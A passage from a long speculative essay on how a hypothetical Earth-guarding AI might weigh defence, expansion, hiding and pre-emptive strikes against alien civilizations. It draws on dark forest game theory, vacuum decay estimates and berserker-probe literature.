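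The AI might do better by moving the Solar System. A huge mirror that reflected sunlight in one direction would push the Sun very gently in the other, and the planets would follow. After five million years, the Solar System could be up to 0.4 light years from its predicted position. If the attacker couldn't tell which way it had gone, a beam powered by a single star would need about 3.6 million years to search the area, at a minute per spot. But the galaxy-wide beam in Millidge's essay is as powerful as about 800 million of these and could finish the search in less than two days. From ten times as far away, the galaxy-wide beam would need about 46 years, because it would be weaker and have more places to search. Precautions at home could therefore defeat an attacker in Andromeda with a single star's beam, but probably not one with a whole galaxy's power.

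Earth has a better chance against projectiles. The critique argues that deflecting a projectile takes far more energy than Millidge implies, about 10²⁰ joules if it weighs a million tonnes. But launching the same projectile at 90% of the speed of light takes a million times as much.

A planet is harder to protect than the 100 km target in the critique's example. The defender in the critique also has 4,000 seconds to deflect the projectile, the time it takes to cover the last light-hour (the distance light travels in an hour). But light from the projectile at that distance would reach Earth only 400 seconds before impact, and the defender's laser light would need about half of that time to reach the projectile. Pushing the projectile clear of the Earth in the time left would take more than a thousand times the energy given in the critique. Even then, the defender would use only about a thousandth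 of the energy the attacker used.

An outpost one light year away could do the same with less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy needed at home, if it also disabled the projectile's steering. A ring of outposts close to home would therefore provide most of the benefit, and outposts in other galaxies would add little protection against projectiles.

### Soft targets, richer enemies and unknown physics

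Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence would win. The commenter under his talk puts the chance at about 80%, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, but concedes that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, since they couldn't change course fast enough to dodge.

This applies to the AI's own outposts. The swarms in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan surround stars, so a distant attacker would know where to aim. The AI could scatter its outposts, as Millidge recommends, but he accepts that this wastes energy. Scattering also slows thinking, because signals take longer to travel between distant parts of a mind. Both drawbacks might be acceptable for outposts that only stand guard, since they need to do little except watch and respond.

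A more serious weakness is the assumption that the two sides are evenly matched. Millidge gives separate reasons why attacking takes more resources than defending, so the critique is too harsh when it calls his argument circular because of this assumption. But an AI that started expanding now would be much weaker than an established neighbour, which could eventually hold millions of galaxies in the grabby aliens model. Even if defending gave the AI a thousandfold advantage, it could still lose to an enemy with a million times its resources.

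Unknown physics could help either side. Millidge says his conclusions no longer apply if wormholes or faster-than-light travel are possible. More territory would do little to protect against such surprises. Faster-than-light attackers could reach undefended galaxies before the AI's guards, and an unstoppable weapon would work as well against a thousand outposts as against one. The best argument for expansion here is Bostrom's, that extra resources could power research, but the results would have to reach home in time.

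### Destruction without conquest

One possible weapon, vacuum decay, wouldn't need aiming. The vacuum, which is the state of space when it contains no particles, may not have the lowest energy possible. If it doesn't, a large enough bubble of a lower-energy state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including any defences. *Destroying the universe* explains that there would be almost no warning, because the edge of the bubble would arrive just behind the light that revealed it.

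Nobody knows whether technology could trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 physicists, and 20 replied. On average, they gave a 46% chance that the vacuum could decay and, if it could, a 19% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it happen. Multiplying the averages gives about 9%, but few physicists held a view close to that. On the second question, 11 answered 0% and five answered 90% or more.

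The main obstacle to triggering vacuum decay is arranging the particles, not supplying the energy. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) calculates that about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons could be enough. Their total energy might be only about 500 joules, roughly what it takes to lift a 50 kg weight by a metre. Ordinary particle collisions would almost never produce this arrangement, though he speculates about future colliders that might.

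Some physicists have proposed tiny black holes as an easier trigger, but recent calculations make this less likely. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that black holes could only weakly encourage decay. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) concludes that they are probably not enough to trigger it in the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles. Allowing for this and other routes, *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger decay at around 25%. The commenter under Carlsmith's talk puts it at about 40%.

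If it is possible to start a bubble, the AI can protect itself only by stopping anyone from trying. A bubble can start anywhere, so the AI would need guards everywhere inside the return radius. This is the strongest reason for it to claim so much space, since claiming less would leave more places where somebody else could start a bubble that would reach the Earth.

But settlements placed as guards could also increase the danger. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that the risk accumulates as independent groups spread. If each of 100,000 settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering vacuum decay in any million years, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10% in the first million years and 63% within ten million. *Destroying the universe* models colonized galaxies that might each trigger decay, and finds that those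 at the frontier are the most likely to survive, because bubbles that start behind them can't catch up. The Earth would be at the centre, where survival is least likely.

A singleton's guards would not want to destroy the planet they were guarding, so the added risk would come from accidents or from guards whose goals had changed. Attackers would usually have little reason to trigger decay either, because it would leave them with nothing. The danger would come from those who wanted to use it as a threat, valued destruction itself, or were careless.

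### When does more territory help?

Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to win. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the attack succeeds when

A > k × D

An attacker who only wants resources won't spend more than it expects to gain. If the AI's territory is worth H and it spends a share s of this on defence, winning costs the attacker at least k × s × H and gains it at most H. The attack makes sense only if

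k × s < 1

The size of the territory cancels out. If k is 1,000, an AI with one star that spends a thousandth of its resources on defence is as well protected as an AI with a thousand galaxies that spends the same fraction. An AI that cares only about the Earth could spend nearly everything it has on defence, so even a small defensive advantage would be enough. Millidge similarly argues that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would end up with fewer if it invaded its neighbours than if it stayed in its own galaxy.

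Extra territory therefore helps mainly against attackers who would accept a loss because they hate the AI, object to what it is doing or fear that it will attack them. *Colder Wars* argues that such fear makes first strikes in space almost inevitable. Against these attackers, expansion changes the outcome only if A is between k times what the AI could spend at home and k times what it could spend after expanding.

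A hostile civilization with a million galaxies might be willing to devote the output of 10,000 of them to a war. If k is 10,000, an AI with the Milky Way can hold out without expanding further. If k is 1,000, it needs the output of ten galaxies. If k is 1, it needs the output of 10,000, which it probably couldn't collect before such a powerful neighbour claimed them. A richer enemy shifts the range of k in which expansion helps towards higher values.

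This calculation favors expansion because it assumes that all of the AI's resources can help defend home. With 25,000 years' warning, help could come from no more than about 12,500 light years away, because orders would have to travel out before reinforcements could travel back. That range covers only a small part of the Milky Way. Forces farther away could help only if they were already in position or lay in the attacker's path.

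Denial doesn't have this problem, since it is meant to stop attackers from establishing themselves within range of the Earth. A guard powered by a star would at first face only a newly arrived probe of a few kilograms. Denial is useful if outposts are easy to hold but the Earth is hard to shield, as the calculations about beams suggest.

| | The Earth is easy to shield | The Earth is hard to shield |
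|---|---|---|
| Outposts are easy to hold | Modest holdings are enough, except against a much richer enemy | Expansion helps by keeping attackers out of range |
| Outposts are hard to hold | Distant outposts fall, but the Earth survives without them | Extra territory protects little |

The top right case favors defensive expansion most, but it doesn't justify expanding everywhere. Apart from vacuum decay, the threats in this section weaken with distance because beams become harder to aim and projectiles give more warning. Guards in the nearest galaxies would therefore remove more of the risk than guards billions of light years away.

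The AI would have to reach distant galaxies first to have the defender's advantage there. If a hostile civilization already held Andromeda, the AI would have to attack at a disadvantage to remove it.

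## Does dark forest reasoning justify striking first?

If the AI attacked possible rivals before they spread, it wouldn't have to drive them out of whole galaxies later. The best-known argument for such pre-emptive strikes comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares the universe to a forest where every civilization is a silent hunter that shoots anyone it finds. According to the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations may be common but keep quiet for fear that another will destroy them.

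The novel's argument starts from two axioms. Survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Liu then adds two ideas:

- The "chain of suspicion": neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. Messages that take years to arrive can't settle the matter, and a hostile civilization could send the same friendly messages as a peaceful one.
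- The "technological explosion": a weak civilization may become strong in less time than a message or weapon takes to reach it, so its present weakness is no comfort.

Waiting to learn more therefore looks dangerous, and the novel concludes that a civilization should stay silent and destroy any others it finds. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that civilizations travelling at nearly the speed of light would have an especially strong motive to hide or strike first, because new threats would emerge very quickly from their point of view.

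Hiding and striking first need separate arguments. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, accepts that it makes sense to fear genocidal aliens but denies that this fear makes it rational to become genocidal. Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, compares Liu's universe to Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a government to protect them from one another. But Yu's revised rule is only to stay hidden, partly because an attacker can't be sure that more advanced civilizations won't notice the attack.

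### Naudé's two games

Naudé presents the case for striking as two small games, based on a 2020 article by Shehab Yasser. The players are Earth and an alien civilization near the closest star. In both games, a civilization loses M if the other destroys it, and the attacker gains g, the value of preventing possible future hostile action. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides.

In the first game, Earth chooses whether to broadcast. If it stays silent, both sides get zero. If it broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. They get zero from replying or staying silent and g from striking, so they strike. Earth foresees this and stays silent.

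In the second game, the aliens already know about the Earth and move first. If they strike, they gain g and the Earth loses M. If they do nothing, the Earth can either strike, in which case it gains g and the aliens lose M, or leave them alone, in which case both get zero. The Earth would prefer g to zero, so the aliens strike first.

The payoffs guarantee these results because a strike takes no resources, always succeeds and brings no retaliation, while peaceful contact brings no benefit. Naudé mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's location, but neither game includes this risk. The first game also rewards the aliens for averting a danger, even though leaving the Earth alone never harms them in that game. The second game includes the danger but counts it twice, because the aliens avoid losing M and also receive g.

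Suppose that g is 10 and M is 100. The table changes one assumption of the first game at a time.

| Change | What striking is worth to the aliens | When striking stops being best |
|---|---|---|
| A strike costs k | 10 − k | k is above 10 |
| Replying peacefully is worth b | 10 | b is above 10 |
| Striking gets the attacker destroyed with probability x | 10 × (1 − x) − 100 × x | x is above 1 in 11 |
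| A strike fails with probability f, without consequences | 10 × (1 − f) | Only if it always fails |

A weapon's unreliability is therefore not enough by itself to deter a first strike. It matters if striking uses a lot of resources or a failed strike brings retaliation. Putting survival first doesn't always favour striking either. If M is 1,000 instead of 100, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to make striking a mistake.

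In the second game, a small change in the payoff from striking can turn certain war into certain peace. If striking reduces either side's payoff by 9, the Earth would still attack if left alone, so the aliens attack first. If it reduces the payoff by 11, the Earth would not attack, so the aliens have nothing to fear. Setting g to zero removes the double counting, and then even the smallest reduction is enough for peace.

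To bring back a reason to strike, the game needs some chance, r, that the Earth would attack anyway. Doing nothing then loses the aliens 100 × r on average, and striking loses them k + 100 × x. Striking is better only if

r > x + k/100

If the aliens would lose 1 unit by striking and face a 5% risk of retaliation, they should strike only if they think the chance of an attack from Earth is above 6%.

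Naudé cites Yasser, Su (2021) and Stolk as showing that the best policy is to stay silent and, if discovered, to strike first. But Stolk (2019), in *What to do when meeting ET*, concludes that the dark forest theory is internally incoherent and that humanity shouldn't follow it.

### How sure must an attacker be?

*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) builds a more careful model and proves its results with a computer proof checker. It finds that the novel's two axioms are too weak, since they would also hold in a universe where civilizations could verify one another's intentions and live in peace. The final model does not use the axiom about limited matter.

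Ou also shows that suspicion doesn't have to keep growing. Suppose that 10% of civilizations attack everyone they find. If the share of peaceful civilizations willing to strike always equals the danger they perceive, the danger rises from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and eventually approaches certainty. Ou concluded in an earlier version of the article that any initial fear would grow like this, but corrected the mistake in the September 2026 revision. Any initial fear would grow only if some peaceful civilizations would strike when they are hardly afraid at all. If no peaceful civilization would strike at a 10% danger, the danger stays at 10%.

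In Ou's model, a strike destroys its target with probability q, and a failed strike reveals the attacker, which the target then strikes back at with the same chance of success. If r is the probability that the other side will strike, K the cost of striking and M the loss from extinction, striking is better than waiting when

r > 1 − q + K/(q × M)

If strikes cost almost nothing and succeed 95% of the time, a civilization should strike when it puts the danger above 5%. If they succeed 70% of the time, it should strike only when it puts the danger above 30%. A cost equal to 5% of the loss from extinction raises these thresholds to about 10% and 37%.

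Peace and war are often both stable, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Ou then considers a civilization that thinks a peaceful neighbour is equally likely to strike or wait. If 10% of civilizations are hostile and strikes use almost no resources, striking is its safer choice whenever a strike has more than a 45% chance of success.

The formula, however, assumes that a successful strike prevents the other side's attack. But two weapons travelling between stars could pass each other in flight. Destroying a civilization 100 light years away protects the attacker only if the target would not have launched its own weapon for at least another century. If both sides launch at about the same time, striking doesn't improve either side's chance of survival.

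Ou tested the argument in two simulations. In the first, new civilizations copied the habits of survivors. When 10% of civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70% of the time, striking almost died out in all twelve runs. Strikers mostly killed civilizations that hadn't found them, and they lost more from failed strikes and exposure than they saved by removing threats.

In the second simulation, civilizations grew at different rates and decided for themselves whether to strike. Peaceful ones attacked 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. No one had to be hostile for this to happen, but strikes became much rarer when attackers lost more by striking. Raising that loss from 0.05% to 5% of the loss from extinction cut the typical share of discoveries that ended in a strike from 36% to 1%.

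A powerful AI might therefore find it worthwhile to destroy much weaker newcomers, but it would have trouble knowing who was weak. If it saw a primitive civilization 1,000 light years away, its strike would land at least 2,000 years after the light it saw had left that civilization. The possibility of a technological explosion is part of the case for attacking early, but it also makes it risky to assume that the target will still be weak.

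### What if someone else is watching?

An attacker also has to worry about civilizations it hasn't found. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) cites Janne Korhonen's 2013 argument that an attacker can escape punishment only if it identifies the target correctly, hits it, destroys it and provokes no reply from anyone else. Even if the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance of punishment is 18.5%. With the example payoffs of 10 and 100, that is about twice the risk at which striking stops being worthwhile.

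Dam examined sixteen analyses of first strikes, ten of which assume that everyone involved is already known. Dam asks how likely unknown civilizations must be to intervene before the answer from such an analysis becomes unreliable. In one example, a civilization knows that its neighbour will attack in every period after the first. Over three periods, it survives an average of 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, provided nobody else intervenes. Striking remains better, whatever else the civilization believes, if the chance of outside intervention is at most 44.5%. Over 201 periods, this limit falls to about 4%.

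Above the limit, striking may still be best, but the civilization has to consider whether the outsiders would punish it, help it or destroy the neighbour themselves. The same uncertainty affects arguments for restraint, since Dam proves that the limit is below 50% for every policy. In another of Dam's examples, striking helps a civilization by revealing it to a weak enemy. The weak enemy attacks it first, with only a 10% chance of success, but the chance that the target is already gone is just enough to make a stronger enemy better off attacking elsewhere.

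Other analyses reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about who is present:

- Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) consider only humanity and one alien civilization. They find that attacking is the safer choice, as in a Cold War game, but add that it might be premature to conclude that we should.
- Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist and that something stops them from attacking. If both sides recognized this, neither would need to strike. But the argument doesn't identify what restrains the others, and they may simply not have found us.
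- Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy (2024) find that a strong civilization may attack a growing one if it expects to fall behind and doesn't know the other's intentions. Attacks in their model arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target.
- Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, include a game in which many civilizations have found the same planet and each would prefer someone else to destroy it. As their number grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of striking and v the value of the planet's destruction. If c is a tenth of v, this is 90%. The strikes are anonymous, so nobody fears retaliation.

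The last result shows that a planet could be in serious danger even if each observer is unlikely to attack. It also gives an AI that finds such a planet a reason to wait, because another observer may attack the planet instead.

### Is there any sign of strikes?

Smith objects that space is too transparent for civilizations to stay hidden. The most advanced ones could examine every star with enormous telescopes or send probes, so if they destroyed everyone they could see, they should have found and destroyed Earth by now. If they are all hiding their capabilities, it's unclear who would carry out the attacks. However, this argument is weak evidence because only survivors can make it.

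In 2025, Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and Avi Loeb suggested in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* that the object, which came from another star system, might be a hostile craft of the kind the dark forest hypothesis predicts, though they described their paper as largely a teaching exercise. They noted that the object's path took it unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and calculated that it could brake while hidden behind the Sun and reach Earth in late November or early December.

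It did neither. Telescopes showed gas and dust streaming from it, as from other comets, and it passed the Earth at a distance of about 270 million km. Later searches found no artificial signals. It would also have been too slow for a surprise attack. It approached the Solar System at about 58 km per second, and at that speed the journey from the nearest star would take more than 20,000 years, plenty of time for a technological explosion.

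### Striking a civilization that has spread

A strike works best against a civilization that lives in one place. If a weapon destroys a settlement 99 times out of 100, it has a 37% chance of destroying all of 100 settlements, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of destroying all of 1,000. The attacker would also have to find every settlement, and any survivors would have a reason to take revenge.

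Light lag can make a first strike too late to stop an expanding civilization. Suppose an attacker sees a civilization start to expand and immediately sends a weapon at almost the speed of light. If the target is expanding at half the speed of light, its frontier will reach the attacker's home at about the same time as the weapon reaches the target's home, however far apart they are. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilizations expand faster than half the speed of light, so their frontiers would reach the attacker's home before the weapon reached theirs.

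An attacker has to be nearby to stop an expansion before it starts. Probes travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would take about 21 years to reach the nearest star. Only an attacker within about 10 light years could see them leave and hit the Solar System before they arrived. If the construction of a Dyson swarm revealed the plan 31 years before launch, that distance would rise to about 26 light years. An AI that wanted to strike every newcomer in time would therefore need outposts throughout the region it was guarding. Striking first is a possible use for distant territory, but it wouldn't save the AI the effort of claiming it.

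Fear of such strikes can be a reason to expand, because a civilization with many settlements is much harder to wipe out. The benefit is smaller for the forest AI, which can't scatter its forests. Machines stationed elsewhere could replant the forests after an attack, if replacements would satisfy the AI's goal, and their threat of revenge might deter an attack.

Expanding to survive an alien attack may also provoke one. Seth Baum and colleagues (2011), quoted by Naudé, warn humanity not to look like a rapidly expanding civilization, because aliens might strike before we could grow into a threat to them or others. Unlike Liu's hunters, these aliens would spare civilizations that seemed unlikely to expand.

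A civilization that wants only to survive is in the most danger at the start, when others can see its preparations but all its people are still in one place. The forest AI would remain vulnerable after that stage, because its expansion could be visible for millions of years and the forests would be exposed throughout.

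## Is hiding safer than expanding?

A visible expansion could leave the forests exposed to attack for millions of years, so the AI might prefer to stay unnoticed. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson mentions self-defence as a reason aliens might not want to be found. How well hiding works depends on which traces a civilization can suppress and what its rivals are looking for.

### What gives a civilization away

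*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculated how far away astronomers could detect humanity's traces with instruments that exist or are in development.

| Trace | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 light years |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | 5.7 light years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 light years |
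| City lights | 0.036 light years |

An AI could remove all these traces by switching off the transmitters and lights and ending the pollution. Until it did, older civilizations might detect them from much farther away. The distance at which a receiver can detect a radio signal grows with the square root of the receiver's area, so one with 10,000 times the area could detect the phone networks from 400 light years.

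The AI couldn't call back signals that had already left. Kaltenegger and Faherty (2021), in *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth*, identified stars from which observers could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun, and found that human radio waves had already reached 75 of these stars. Any observers there would also be well placed to receive transmissions to spacecraft. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, found that NASA's transmissions to spacecraft covered only about 15% of the sky in 20 years, but were on average 20 times as frequent in the strip of sky from which the Earth's passage is visible, because most of the spacecraft travel in nearly the same plane as the planets.

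Life on Earth has been detectable for much longer than technology has. Kaltenegger and Faherty say that oxygen in the atmosphere could have revealed this life for a billion years. The light that left Earth at the start of that period is now far beyond the Milky Way, and nothing the AI sends can overtake it.

Large engineering projects would add waste heat. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, explains that a civilization can avoid radiating the energy it collects only by storing it or beaming it away, and that neither method can handle a star's whole output indefinitely. Chemical storage holds about one electronvolt per atom, roughly the energy of a chemical bond. At that density, a store with the mass of Mercury would fill up in less than an hour if it took in the Sun's whole output.

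Running the machines colder wouldn't hide the heat either. It would shift the glow to longer wavelengths, but a radiator at 30 degrees above absolute zero needs 10,000 times the area of one at room temperature to give off the same power. Garrett calculates that at one radio frequency, machines at 10 degrees above absolute zero would look fourteen times as bright as machines at 30 degrees.

Human astronomers can already search for this heat. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes a survey of about five million stars that found a few candidates, though Garrett reports that dusty background galaxies may have contaminated many of the measurements. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, found no sign of such heat in 129 nearby galaxies. In galaxies that form few new stars, their method can detect a civilization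 that uses as little as 4–5% of the galaxy's starlight.

Launching probes could also attract attention. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (2016) suggests that leakage from beams used to transfer energy and drive spacecraft may be the most noticeable sign of an advanced civilization. *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2026) considers a 1.5-trillion-watt laser pushing a one-tonne sail. About 5% of the light misses the sail, and a distant observer in its path would see a flash lasting about 30 seconds. NASA's new Roman telescope could detect the flash from anywhere in the Galaxy if the beam pointed towards it. Aligning the parts of the laser nine times as precisely would reduce the light that misses the sail to less than 0.1%.

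### Masking a planet

*A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (Kipping and Teachey, 2016) describes how a planet's inhabitants could hide it from one common detection method. When a planet passes in front of its star, or transits, the star looks slightly dimmer. The Earth blocks about 0.008% of the Sun's light. During the transit, the inhabitants could shine a laser at the observer to replace the missing light.

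The laser can be much weaker than the light it replaces because it shines in only one direction. Its peak power is

P = ½ × (r/R)² × (λ/D)² × L

where r and R are the radii of the planet and the star, λ is the laser's wavelength, D is the width of the laser's aperture and L is the star's total power. For the Earth and a 10-metre laser, this is 58 million watts. About 30 million watts, for roughly ten hours a year, would be enough to fool a survey like that of NASA's Kepler telescope, which records only part of the spectrum. The observer's distance doesn't matter, because the laser light and the sunlight fade at the same rate.

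Masking the transit at every wavelength would take about 250 million watts and thousands of lasers of different colours. Hiding only the signs of oxygen and ozone would take about 160,000 watts.

Each star with possible observers needs its own beam. Kaltenegger and Faherty count 1,402 stars within 326 light years from which the Earth's transits are currently visible. Masking the transits from all of them at every wavelength would take roughly 500 million watts on average, about half the output of a large power station. Aiming would be a bigger problem than power. At 33 light years, the beam would be only a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a telescope elsewhere in the target system would still see the transit.

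Other detection methods would defeat the mask. Kipping and Teachey point out that observers could find the planet from the wobble its gravity causes in the star, and might become suspicious if they saw no transit. Hiding only the oxygen would avoid this mismatch, but a direct image of the planet could still reveal its atmosphere. Kipping and Teachey conclude that the lasers might be more useful for attracting attention than for hiding. Switching on the mask could also look strange, since anyone already watching the transits would see them stop.

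### Searchers and settlers

Even perfect concealment protects only against rivals that search for their targets, like the hunters in the dark forest hypothesis. A civilization that sends probes to every star will reach Earth whether or not it has noticed anything there.

| | Rivals that search for targets | Rivals that settle everything in their path |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Works if the AI suppresses the traces they look for | Fails, because they come anyway and find the surrounding space undefended |
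| Expand | Makes the AI easier to find, though harder to destroy completely | Can stop them if the AI's guards get there first |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that settlers would reach an undefended Earth, and that guards in distant galaxies would stop them half the time. Expansion then lowers the risk by five percentage points. Hiding is still safer if expansion adds more than five points by attracting searchers who would otherwise have missed Earth.

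Nobody can measure either risk, but the case for expecting settlers is somewhat stronger than the case for expecting searchers. If humanity is early, the grabby aliens model gives a reason to expect settlers. The case for searchers relies partly on the idea that space seems empty because everyone is hiding. Sandberg and colleagues object that explanations of this kind work only if the behaviour is extremely reliable. If 99% of a thousand civilizations hid, ten would still be visible.

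### Would conspicuous civilizations die out?

*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) proposes that natural selection could make civilizations quiet. If life is common, species from different planets meet fairly often, and these meetings often end in extinction, then species that advertise themselves would tend to disappear, and the typical survivor would be hard to see. Survivors would not need to hide deliberately, since some might survive just because they never took much interest in exploring or sending signals.

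The argument assumes that inhabited planets are hard to find unless their inhabitants reveal them. Earth casts doubt on this, because its oxygen has been a detectable sign of life for a billion years. Selection might still work against civilizations that show signs of technology, if attackers ignore planets that have only plants and animals.

Kent also argues that if a conspicuous civilization suddenly goes quiet, others may guess that an attacker has taken its planet, and they may go looking for the attacker. But if this risk deters everyone from attacking, conspicuous civilizations can keep broadcasting safely. He thinks that in practice some species would attack readily, others would watch first and many would stay at home. He therefore expects selection to make conspicuous civilizations much rarer, but not to eliminate them. Selection may therefore be too unreliable to explain an empty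 sky.

His argument also gives peaceful civilizations a reason to attack. A noisy neighbour might draw predators to the area, and a quiet civilization could expose itself while looking for a new home, so it might decide that destroying the neighbour was less dangerous. An expanding AI would therefore have to worry about peaceful civilizations as well as predators.

### Expanding without being seen

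The AI might avoid some of this danger by expanding quietly. In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Vinding imagines a future in which Earth's rulers send AI-driven probes to other stars. His "quiet expansionist aliens" spread as widely as grabby aliens but don't visibly change the space they hold. They let life evolve there and intervene only to stop new civilizations from becoming powerful enough to rival them. They might do this to avoid enemies, to study newcomers or to keep their own settlements from drifting apart.

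One objection to hiding is that a single rebellious group could break the silence. Vinding replies that a much larger loyal majority could pursue the rebels and stop them. A singleton whose copies all kept its goal would be less likely to face rebels.

A patient AI could launch probes with far less power than a Dyson swarm provides, which weakens another objection, that quiet expanders might have too little energy to compete with noisy ones. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a way to extract about 10¹⁸ watts from a star's rotation. This is tens of thousands of times humanity's power use, yet the waste heat would be about a hundred million times fainter than that of a full Dyson swarm. Collecting the same power from the star's light would produce similarly faint waste heat.

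On Armstrong and Sandberg's energy assumptions, sending 420 antimatter probes to every galaxy inside the return radius would take less than 200,000 years with this much power, compared with twelve hours for a complete swarm. The difference is small compared with journeys of millions or billions of years.

The probes would also have to stay quiet after they arrived, which rules out building large swarms. Modest guard posts would be very hard to see from another galaxy. Guards that used the entire output of 1,000 average stars in a galaxy of 100 billion would use one part in 100 million of the starlight. The typical upper limit that Curtis and colleagues set for galaxies with little star formation is 0.3%, about 300,000 times higher. Someone in the same galaxy would have a better chance of noticing the guards, because they could examine individual stars.

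However, hidden guards can't warn anyone off, because nobody knows they are there. Rivals might keep arriving, and the guards could give themselves away whenever they fought.

### What would the forest AI choose?

An AI that wants as much as possible can't stay hidden for long, because it wants to use the stars, which produces heat. The forest AI needs only enough energy to look after the Earth and maintain its defences, so it loses little by giving up visible engineering. Kent suggests humanity might consider similar restraint and learn to live almost indefinitely on the resources of the Solar System.

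But the forest AI can't fully hide what it is protecting. Plants and plankton produce the oxygen that reveals life on Earth, and removing it would defeat the AI's purpose. At best, the AI could hide itself, so that the Earth looked like a living planet without technology, as it did for most of its history. This might protect it from rivals that attack only other civilizations, but not from those that want living planets for themselves.

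Even this disguise would be imperfect, because distant observers would receive a century or more of radio signals followed by silence. By Kent's reasoning, they might correctly suspect that something else had taken over the planet.

Quiet expansion looks better for this AI than hiding alone, provided small guard posts can stop settlers. If the guards would need swarms of collectors to win, the AI would have to choose between being hard to see and being able to defend itself.

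### Could it hide now and expand later?

The AI wouldn't have to decide immediately. Kent suggests that a thoughtful species might watch for a long time before revealing itself. Telescopes only receive light, so the AI could look for rivals without giving itself away. Meanwhile, it could test its probes and strengthen its defences. It could also stop hiding later, but it couldn't undo an expansion that others had already seen.

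An AI that waited a million years before expanding would probably lose little territory. If aliens were approaching at the same speed as its probes, the two frontiers would meet at most half a million light years closer to the AI's home.

An AI that waited until aliens became visible could lose far more, as the title of Aaronson's article suggests. Suppose that aliens set out from 800 million light years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If they travel at half the speed of light, their frontier is 400 million light years away when the AI first sees them, and the AI can claim about 200 million light years in their direction by expanding at the same speed. If both sides travel at 99% of the speed of light, the aliens are only 8 million light years away when they become visible, and the AI can claim about 4 million, not far beyond Andromeda. An AI that wanted a wide buffer against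 fast settlers would have to start expanding before it saw them.

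## Are self-replicating machines the threat, including one's own?

To claim a wide buffer, the AI would have to fill distant galaxies with self-copying machines before it had seen any enemy. Some writers think such machines are a greater danger than the civilizations that build them. If these writers are right, the forest AI has to worry about its own probes as well as those of other civilizations.

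A berserker is a hostile self-replicating probe that seeks out and destroys other civilizations. The name comes from stories that Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963, about war machines that keep killing long after their builders' war has ended. The scientist and novelist David Brin took the idea seriously in *The Great Silence* (1983), a survey of explanations for the apparent absence of aliens. His popular account, *Xenology*, describes two ways such machines could get loose. Somebody might release them by accident, as Saberhagen imagined, or a paranoid species might send them out on purpose to bomb any source of radio signals. Brin credits the second version to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford.

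Brin's explanation of the silence, unlike most, doesn't depend on life or intelligence being rare, or on every civilization behaving the same way. In a passage that Felton (2022) quotes in *The Berserker Hypothesis*, Brin supposes that most civilizations send out friendly probes carrying messages, but that one in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 is xenophobic and adds bombs to its probes. "It need only happen once" for the Galaxy to stay silent from then on. According to Science Frontiers, Brin considered this one of only two explanations that fit all the observations, and he found both depressing.

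### How one builder could be enough

The berserker hypothesis depends on the Galaxy having had many civilizations. At Brin's lowest figure, one hostile builder in 10,000 civilizations, the chance that at least one built berserkers is 1% if the Galaxy has had 100 civilizations and 63% if it has had 10,000. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, cite one optimistic estimate of 42,000 civilizations in the Milky Way today. That many would raise the chance to 98.5%.

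Self-replicating machines can carry on after their builders are gone. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) cites an estimate that such probes could explore every star in the Milky Way in ten million years. Even at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, they could do it within two billion years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). A civilization that survived only a few centuries after launching them could still determine what happened in the Galaxy for billions of years.

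The builders don't have to be hostile either. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 exchange of letters in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj explain how a harmless probe could become dangerous. A finished probe is a richer and more accessible source of material than an asteroid, so each probe needs a rule against consuming other probes. If a copying fault breaks the rule, the faulty probe and its descendants will start consuming the others. The same reasoning applies to an inhabited planet, where a probe that had lost the instruction to leave cities alone could take them apart without any intent to harm anyone.

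### Would prudent civilizations refuse to build them?
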